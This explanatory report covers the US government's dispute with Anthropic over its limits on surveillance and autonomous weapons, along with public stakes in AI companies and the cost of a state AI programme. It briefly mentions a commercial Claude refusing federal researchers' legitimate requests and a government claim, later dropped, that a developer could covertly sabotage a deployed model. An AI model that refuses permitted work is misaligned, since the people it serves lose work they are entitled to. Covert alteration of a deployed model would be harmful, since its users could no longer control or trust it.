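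The government usually needs a supplier's consent to change a commercial contract, but it can end the contract whenever it chooses. A supplier that wants the next contract therefore has a strong reason to agree to the change.

Limits on use are also hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how its customer uses the model. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter a model once it was running on government systems, or shut it down, so it relied entirely on the department's promise to respect its limits.

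### The Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4511) lets the president require companies to fill government orders first if he considers those orders necessary for national defence. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

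The section clearly suits chips or computing time, but using it to remove a developer's limits on use would be new. Commerce Department rules (15 C.F.R. § 700.13) let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its two limits are regular terms and that it has never sold the department a version of Claude without them. The government could reply that it wants the same model and that contract terms should not defeat a law about securing supplies.

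The government's case would be weaker if it also wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests, because that would mean making a new product. A court might then have to decide whether forced retraining violates Anthropic's freedom of speech. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so these questions remain open.

The US government has already applied the Defense Production Act to AI developers in a milder form. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering provisions to make companies report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

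### Classification and clearances

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. Officials therefore normally cannot classify a method that a company discovers with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats some information about them as secret no matter who produces it. It is unclear how that rule would apply if a commercial model derived such information independently.

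A developer that takes on secret work needs a clearance for its facilities, and the staff who do that work need personal clearances, which normally go only to American citizens. Judges rarely intervene when the government refuses a clearance, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that such decisions belong to the executive branch. For now, a developer can assign cleared employees to the secret work and hire whomever it likes for everything else. In the kind of project that Aschenbrenner predicts, all the core research would happen at a secure site, so the government would in effect choose the whole research staff.

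### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, so the controls can affect hiring. The rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, including most openly published models.

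The June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models targeted foreign users, but it led the company to withdraw the models from domestic users too. It is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet without receiving its weights has received an export. No court is known to have ruled on the order, and a challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 law exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

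### Supply-chain-risk designation

Two laws allow the secretary of war to exclude a risky supplier from sensitive computer systems. Under both, he has to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign agents would hide malicious code in military equipment. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. Their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in a few words that later decided two court cases:

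| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling on Anthropic's designation | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

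Neither law lets the secretary order a company to change its product. But a designation can be very expensive for the company, so the threat of one may have the same effect as an order.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a top-secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated these exclusions as a security risk.

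In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. From December to early March Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

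Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

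Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that already relied on it had up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from the large cloud companies that run its models, because they also sell to the military.

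The formal findings came afterwards. On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under both laws, and the only analysis supporting the first designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the full FASCSA determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

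The government's strongest pressure on Anthropic came through customers other than the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because the two laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

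By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could secretly disable or change Claude during a war. The company had shown that it had no access to models running on military systems, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than other frontier models, all of which are hard to inspect from inside. It conceded too that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

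The remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that they distrusted it mainly because it had criticised them in public, and that the measures were therefore unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before imposing the measures, and that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on a contract term. The emails damaged the government's case, because officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have been finishing a contract with it.

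Lin's order protected Anthropic from punishment but left the department free to choose its suppliers, so Anthropic had no right to remain one.

### The appeals court ruling

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

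On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the word "manipulate". He held that Anthropic manipulates how the product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. It found that it was, partly because Claude had once refused researchers' requests at a federal agency and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

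Both incidents look weaker in the California record. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The objection was a question that one executive asked a software supplier, and Amodei had already assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

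The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court held that the refusal of a contract term, not Anthropic's public advocacy, had led to the designation. It accepted that the department had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The majority's reading could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. If that counts as manipulation, almost any of them could be a supply-chain risk whenever the secretary reasonably believes that a refusal might get in the military's way. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict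 with its operational needs. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). No decision on the request is known.

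Rehearings by a full court are rare, but Anthropic has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show that Congress meant different threats.

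Meanwhile both rulings apply. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the 2010 law and related measures by federal agencies. The FASCSA designation remains in force, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and tell contractors to remove it from defence work. Mondaq notes that contractors do not have to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

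The two sides still describe the dispute differently. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But according to the court record, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, and the negotiations failed over two of them. Michael may have meant older terms that were never replaced, but his complaint does not match Anthropic's last offer.

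The break has also been less complete than either side's language suggests. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In April, press reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, dated 27 February, allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had refused to accept. OpenAI then published extracts from the contract and named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores.

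The published clause on weapons is narrower than that promise. It bars the models from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy calls for human judgement over the use of force but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

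The original clause on surveillance relied on existing law too, so it did not rule out the purchases of personal data that Amodei objects to. After strong criticism, including from its own staff, OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. It also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless the parties agree to a further change. The amendment addresses much of Amodei's objection, but the word "intentional" leaves room for analysts to gather information about Americans while looking for something else.

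OpenAI's limits rest on existing law, a contract and its own technical control. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. This could let it notice and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's safety measures as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Outsiders cannot check who is right because the work is secret.

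Only OpenAI and the department can enforce the contract. An American whom the department spied on might never find out, and if they did, they would have to rely on the Constitution and surveillance law. Congress and the department's inspector general could investigate, but neither could make OpenAI withdraw its models.

OpenAI could end the contract or block a use, but either step would be risky after the September ruling. If training a model to refuse is manipulation, a filter that a supplier controls during an operation is an even clearer case. A greater ability to enforce its limits would make OpenAI easier for the department to designate, so those limits are most secure while the department does not want to cross them.

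### Who should decide on lawful uses

The argument for Hegseth's position is that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits is making defence policy without an electoral mandate. In practice, a military that buys from a dozen developers would also have to track a dozen lists of forbidden uses, often within one weapon or intelligence system.

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 is the best evidence for this worry. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. They may have meant this as a concession, but no commander could depend on reaching a company by phone during an attack.

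The case for Anthropic starts from a business's ordinary freedom to decide what it sells. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he never claimed a right to stop it from using someone else's model. A manufacturer also knows its product's weaknesses. An engine maker that says its engine will fail above a certain temperature is not interfering in the conduct of a war, and Amodei made a similar claim about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons. But his objection to surveillance is partly moral, so engineers cannot settle it by building a better model.

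Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By his account, the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set such terms.

The two principles can coexist as long as the government is free to refuse a model that comes with conditions, and the developer is free to keep its conditions and lose the sale. The conflict becomes dangerous if the government punishes a developer for refusing, or if a developer interferes with a product after delivering it. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing, and nobody has shown that Anthropic interfered with a delivered product or planned to. On the evidence so far, the department was entitled to drop Claude but went much too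 far in trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

A developer can easily refuse government work only while there are several good suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", which was a good reason to use one of them rather than threaten compulsion. If a centralised project replaced the competing developers, the state would have nobody else to buy from. A developer's refusal would then amount to a veto, and the government would have a much stronger reason to override it. Congress would have to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons before such a project began, because no supplier could insist on them afterwards.

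## Public shares in AI companies and nationalisation

A government can use contracts, export controls and the Defense Production Act to pressure a company without owning it. It could also take a stake in the company or own it outright. In 2026 Sam Altman, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all favoured some form of public share in AI companies, but they differed widely on how much control it should give the government.

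### Four forms of ownership

Ordinary shares give their owner a claim on the company's value and a vote on who runs it, but a government can hold either right without the other.

| Arrangement | What the state can decide | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake without votes | Nothing | Dividends, if the company pays any, and the gain or loss in the value of its shares |
| Stake with votes or a veto | It can influence the choice of directors, or block certain decisions | The same, in proportion to its shares; a veto on its own brings in no money |
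| Majority ownership | It can usually choose most of the board and, through it, the company's aims and releases | Most of the dividends and most of any gain or loss |
| Full nationalisation | Everything the previous owners decided | All the profits, losses and debts |

The Trump administration already uses the two weaker forms in other industries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to invest about $2 billion in nine quantum computing ventures in return for small, non-controlling stakes, according to Black Engineer. The administration also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* counts more than a dozen companies in which the administration has taken direct positions.

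Only the two stronger forms would let the state set a developer's aim, because a veto can block a model but can't require a developer to build one. Even a majority of the shares may not be enough, because voting power isn't always proportional to ownership. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but their special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

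### OpenAI's 5% offer

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes the passage.

The *Financial Times* reported a more definite version in early July. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, which summarises the report, says OpenAI had proposed that the leading American developers each put 5% of their shares into a government-backed fund. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the shares as a donation of between 1% and 5%, with no taxpayers' money involved. Outlook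 Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026) says Altman had raised the idea with Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries.

The report that OpenAI proposed giving the US government a 5% stake relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. Press summaries do not specify whether the shares would carry votes, though 5% would rarely decide the outcome. They also do not specify whether OpenAI would still give up the shares if Anthropic, Google and Meta refused to do the same. If its offer depends on theirs, OpenAI may never have to give up any. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* cites a source who said that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

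Neither OpenAI nor the White House has announced an agreement since, and the *Financial Times* expected any deal to need approval from Congress. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Giving shares away would be easier before then, while the company has no public shareholders who could object.

### Trump's "partnership"

On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies for the public. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), adding that it would be "a beautiful thing". He did not specify a percentage, a price or who would vote the shares.

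Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reported that members of Trump's administration were also discussing such stakes. But the government has no obvious place to hold them. Trump called for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

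Democrats won heavily in the November midterm elections, helped by voters' suspicion of data centres, but Trump remains president and could still pursue the idea. He hasn't announced a stake in any frontier developer. The White House Accord of September gave the public no shares.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders wants a much larger public stake, with voting rights. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable only in new shares. Immediately after a company paid, the Treasury would own half of it.

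A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. The existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government. If investors put in $15 billion, about $7.5 billion of the added value would belong to the public. This would make it harder for an unprofitable developer to raise money.

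The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, chips for those data centres, or advanced robotics, so it would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI. "AI services" means developing or selling a model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days, which seems hardly possible for a company that uses AI in most of its products.

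Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares, publish their votes every quarter, and name as many company directors as their voting power allowed. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

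Half the votes would give the fund slightly less than control, because it could block a decision but not pass one if all other shareholders opposed it. At a listed company it would usually win, since many small shareholders never vote. At Anthropic, the fund's voting power would depend heavily on one clause, which requires shares of every class. If that clause did not cover the founders' special share, the fund would own half the company but cast only about 25% of the ordinary votes.

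Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in the country (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund could not sell its shares, and he told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. OpenAI could not contribute at present, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

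By August the bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be friendlier, but Trump could veto the bill. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded immediate action (The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*).

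### Ackerman's call for seizure

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize AI companies without compensating their owners. After readers mistook his October column on nationalisation for a bailout plan, he wrote a second, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). In it, he says he had not known that France made huge payments to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He would offer the owners "$20 and bus fare". He sees nationalisation as a question of sovereignty and says the government could use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

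That law doesn't suit the purpose, because it gives the president a say over a company's orders but not ownership of the company. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Ackerman's plan would need a new law and a way around the Constitution's rule on compensation. No member of Congress appears to have proposed such a law, before or after the elections.

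### What the shares are worth

OpenAI raised $15 billion on 12 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Asianet Newsable). Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Reports of the company's resulting valuation range from $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) to $1.8 trillion (Business Standard, *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*). The higher figure includes shares that staff and others have a right to but do not yet hold. The table uses the $1.75 trillion figure from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Business Times).

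| Stake | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Compensation owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as a gift | $62.5 billion | $87.5 billion | $150 billion | None |
| 50%, as a tax | $625 billion | $875 billion | $1.5 trillion | None if the courts accept it as a tax; up to $1.5 trillion if they do not |
| 100%, by nationalisation | $1.25 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $3 trillion | About $3 trillion |

Under the Fifth Amendment, courts usually set "just compensation" for seized property at the market price. A valid tax requires no compensation, which is presumably why Sanders wrote his bill as a tax. The companies would probably argue that it was in effect a seizure. They might also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. No court has ruled on a tax like this.

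The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so buying both companies would add more than 40% to one year's spending. Borrowing the whole sum at 4% would cost $120 billion a year in interest, about what a programme on Apollo's scale would cost today in its peak year. The purchase would still leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands.

These prices are also unreliable. OpenAI's is based on the sale of about 1.2% of the company. An offer for the whole company could raise the price, while talk of nationalisation could lower it. Courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the seizure itself, but the government could argue that an earlier fall caused by an export ban or blacklisting was unrelated to the seizure.

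The state would own two valuable businesses in return for its money, so the purchase would not be a pure loss. It would become one if the state ended the companies' commercial sales to concentrate on a public mission, because their bills would continue. Anthropic alone has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, including data centres. Anthropic's founders would also receive about $175 billion for their 10% stake under full compensation, which helps explain why Ackerman rejects it.

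### Whether the public has earned a share

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public has a claim to these companies because AI draws on humanity's books, art, journalism and computer code, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this shared knowledge to Norway's oil, which now supports a fund worth more than $2 trillion.

DeHaven replies that Norway and Alaska saved income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The American government does not own the nation's novels. If developers stole them, as Sanders says, they owe the writers first. Many of those writers live abroad, so a payment to every American would settle very little of the debt.

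The IndiaAI Mission gives domestic developers public money and compute, and the government might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return, according to Kalash. There is no confirmation that it has done so. If the public's share depends on what the state has provided, even generous help would justify a stake far below half. A start-up worth $1 billion that received $50 million of computing time might owe about 5%. The $3.5 billion tax credit that OpenAI sought for a $10 billion data centre would buy less than 0.3% of the company at its present value.

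The risk that AI will move income from workers to shareholders is a better argument for a large public stake than past contributions are. If that happened, public shares would gain value just as wages fell, which would partly insure people against losing their jobs. Amodei suggested in June, in remarks quoted by Roll Call, that taxes on the companies concerned, or on capital gains, could pay for long-term income support in that case. Taxes don't change who owns the companies, and Congress can adjust them later, but a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes losses. Shares can gain value before a company makes a profit, but the public could not sell them under the Sanders bill, so it would still have to wait for profits.

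### The owner as regulator

DeHaven argues that the government could not neutrally buy from, tax, investigate or prosecute AI companies while owning part of them. If a strict safety rule cut share prices by 10%, a fund worth $7 trillion would lose $700 billion, and every household would see its payment shrink.

Sanders wants ownership for the opposite purpose, to give the public the power to say no. His bill separates the commissioners from the safety regulators and allows directors to accept lower profits. But it also requires the commissioners to protect the fund's solvency, and the politicians who choose them would face voters expecting cheques. A regulator that owned no shares could say no without this conflict of interest.

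Another difficulty is that the fund would own half of every developer. American Action Forum warns that government directors with identical goals would end up coordinating companies that are supposed to compete, although the bill forbids such coordination. The ban also limits how the fund could respond to a race between developers. An owner of all the competitors gains little when one overtakes another, so it has good reason to slow them all down together. Under the bill, the commissioners could vote for caution at each company separately but probably could not arrange a joint pause.

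Kalash would avoid most of these problems by making the state a passive owner. A separate fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and no company would gain immunity from competition law, liability or safety rules. His plan protects regulation well, but the state would not have the influence that Sanders wants.

### Legitimacy and rescue

Giving the public a small stake may protect a developer from harsh regulation or a forced break-up, which Kalash thinks could cost it more than the equity. OpenAI offered a 5% stake when a bill for a 50% stake was before Congress or about to be, and soon after the administration had held up one of OpenAI's models. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was seeking protection, since Altman had reportedly first raised the idea in early 2025.

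A public stake could also make a government bailout more likely, because Congress would find it much harder to refuse one if a developer's collapse cut a payment that millions of people relied on. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing anyone out, but Congress could use other money. Sanders also says the companies would bear the losses if share prices fell, which is true in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for its shares.

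A 5% gift creates less of this pressure, because if OpenAI failed, the government would lose $62.5 billion on paper, and a rescue could easily cost more. Kalash would also have the terms of any stake rule out automatic rescue and require developers to keep essential public services running and deposit their safety documents with a third party. Those conditions would protect the public whether or not it owned shares, so governments could put them into ordinary contracts now.

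## What a state AI programme would cost and who would pay

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $3 trillion, and the government would still have to pay for the next model. It could avoid that expense by hiring developers as contractors or building its own laboratory, but either way it would have to pay for chips, buildings, electricity, staff and security, and for running the finished models.

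### The parts of the bill

Most of the money would go on computing equipment. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' original plan from 2024, put the cost of a European developer at €31.5 billion over three years:

| Part | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Mark-ups on the price of the chips |
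| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

Their assumptions about electricity actually give a bill of about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total.

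The estimate has no separate line for security, although the plan calls for strict protection of sensitive work. Vetting and guards are fairly cheap compared with chips, but protecting a data centre against military attack is expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that putting one deep underground would bring its cost to several hundred billion dollars.

It also leaves out the cost of running finished models for many users. Every answer takes computing power, so a popular model still needs many chips after its training ends. A government that limited its model to a few agencies would avoid most of this expense. If it offered the model to the public, it would have to charge for access, as companies do, or pay for everyone's use.

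### The Manhattan Project and Apollo at today's scale

Adjusting an old project's cost for inflation shows roughly what the same work would cost now. The cost as a share of national output is more useful for judging what a government might be willing to spend, because it shows how large an effort the country made.

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was about 1% of one year's US output, which averaged about $210 billion in that period. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calculated that spending the same share of the economy would have cost $641 billion in 2019, or about 3% of that year's output.

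The US economy was producing $33.01 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026). Applying the old shares to this figure gives the following costs:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Total, adjusted for inflation | $22 billion in 2008 dollars | $309 billion in 2025 dollars |
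| Total as a share of one year's output | About 1% | About 3% |
| The same share of output today | About $330 billion | About $990 billion |
| Peak year as a share of output | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The same share of output today | $132 billion | $132 billion |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of growth for that quarter, but by too little to change these rounded figures.

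Private companies already spend far more than this. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their end-of-October plans at between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is about 2.2% of US output, more than five times the share that either government project took in its peak year. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they spend $132 billion in about two months.

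The comparison overstates private spending on frontier models. The companies' totals include data centres outside the United States, ordinary cloud services and Amazon's warehouses, and much of the new computing power will serve customers. But even if only a fifth of the money went towards frontier AI, that share would still exceed $132 billion.

The federal government could afford a programme on this scale. It spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so $132 billion would take just under 2% of its budget. Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in its peak year. The Manhattan Project took only 1%, because the wartime budget was so large. But Congress has been reluctant to fund even the Genesis Mission, a much smaller AI programme.

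Even if the government spent the same share of the economy on AI as it did on Apollo, it could not outspend the companies. It would have to use some of their chips and data centres for its own project, by agreement or compulsion, so the cost to the budget depends heavily on whether it pays the full market price for them.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national training run

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (July 2025) estimated the largest model that a national project could train. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They assumed ample money and political support, but did not recommend a project or predict that one would happen.

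Their first method starts with a budget:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years. This was 0.8% of US output in 2025, the share that all of NASA received at its peak, or about twice Apollo's own share.
2. Four-fifths of the money buys hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year.
3. The project runs all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. It also uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles that speed.

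This would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations.

Their second method pools the AI chips that American companies were likely to own. Together, these would match 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip then in wide use, and could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and 500 times as many as xAI's Grok 3, the largest model at the time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had concluded that training runs of about this size would likely be possible by 2030 without a national project.

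Berg and Ho did not expect electricity to prevent such a run. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $8 billion, and suggested that the government use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. It could also requisition power from existing plants near large data centres.

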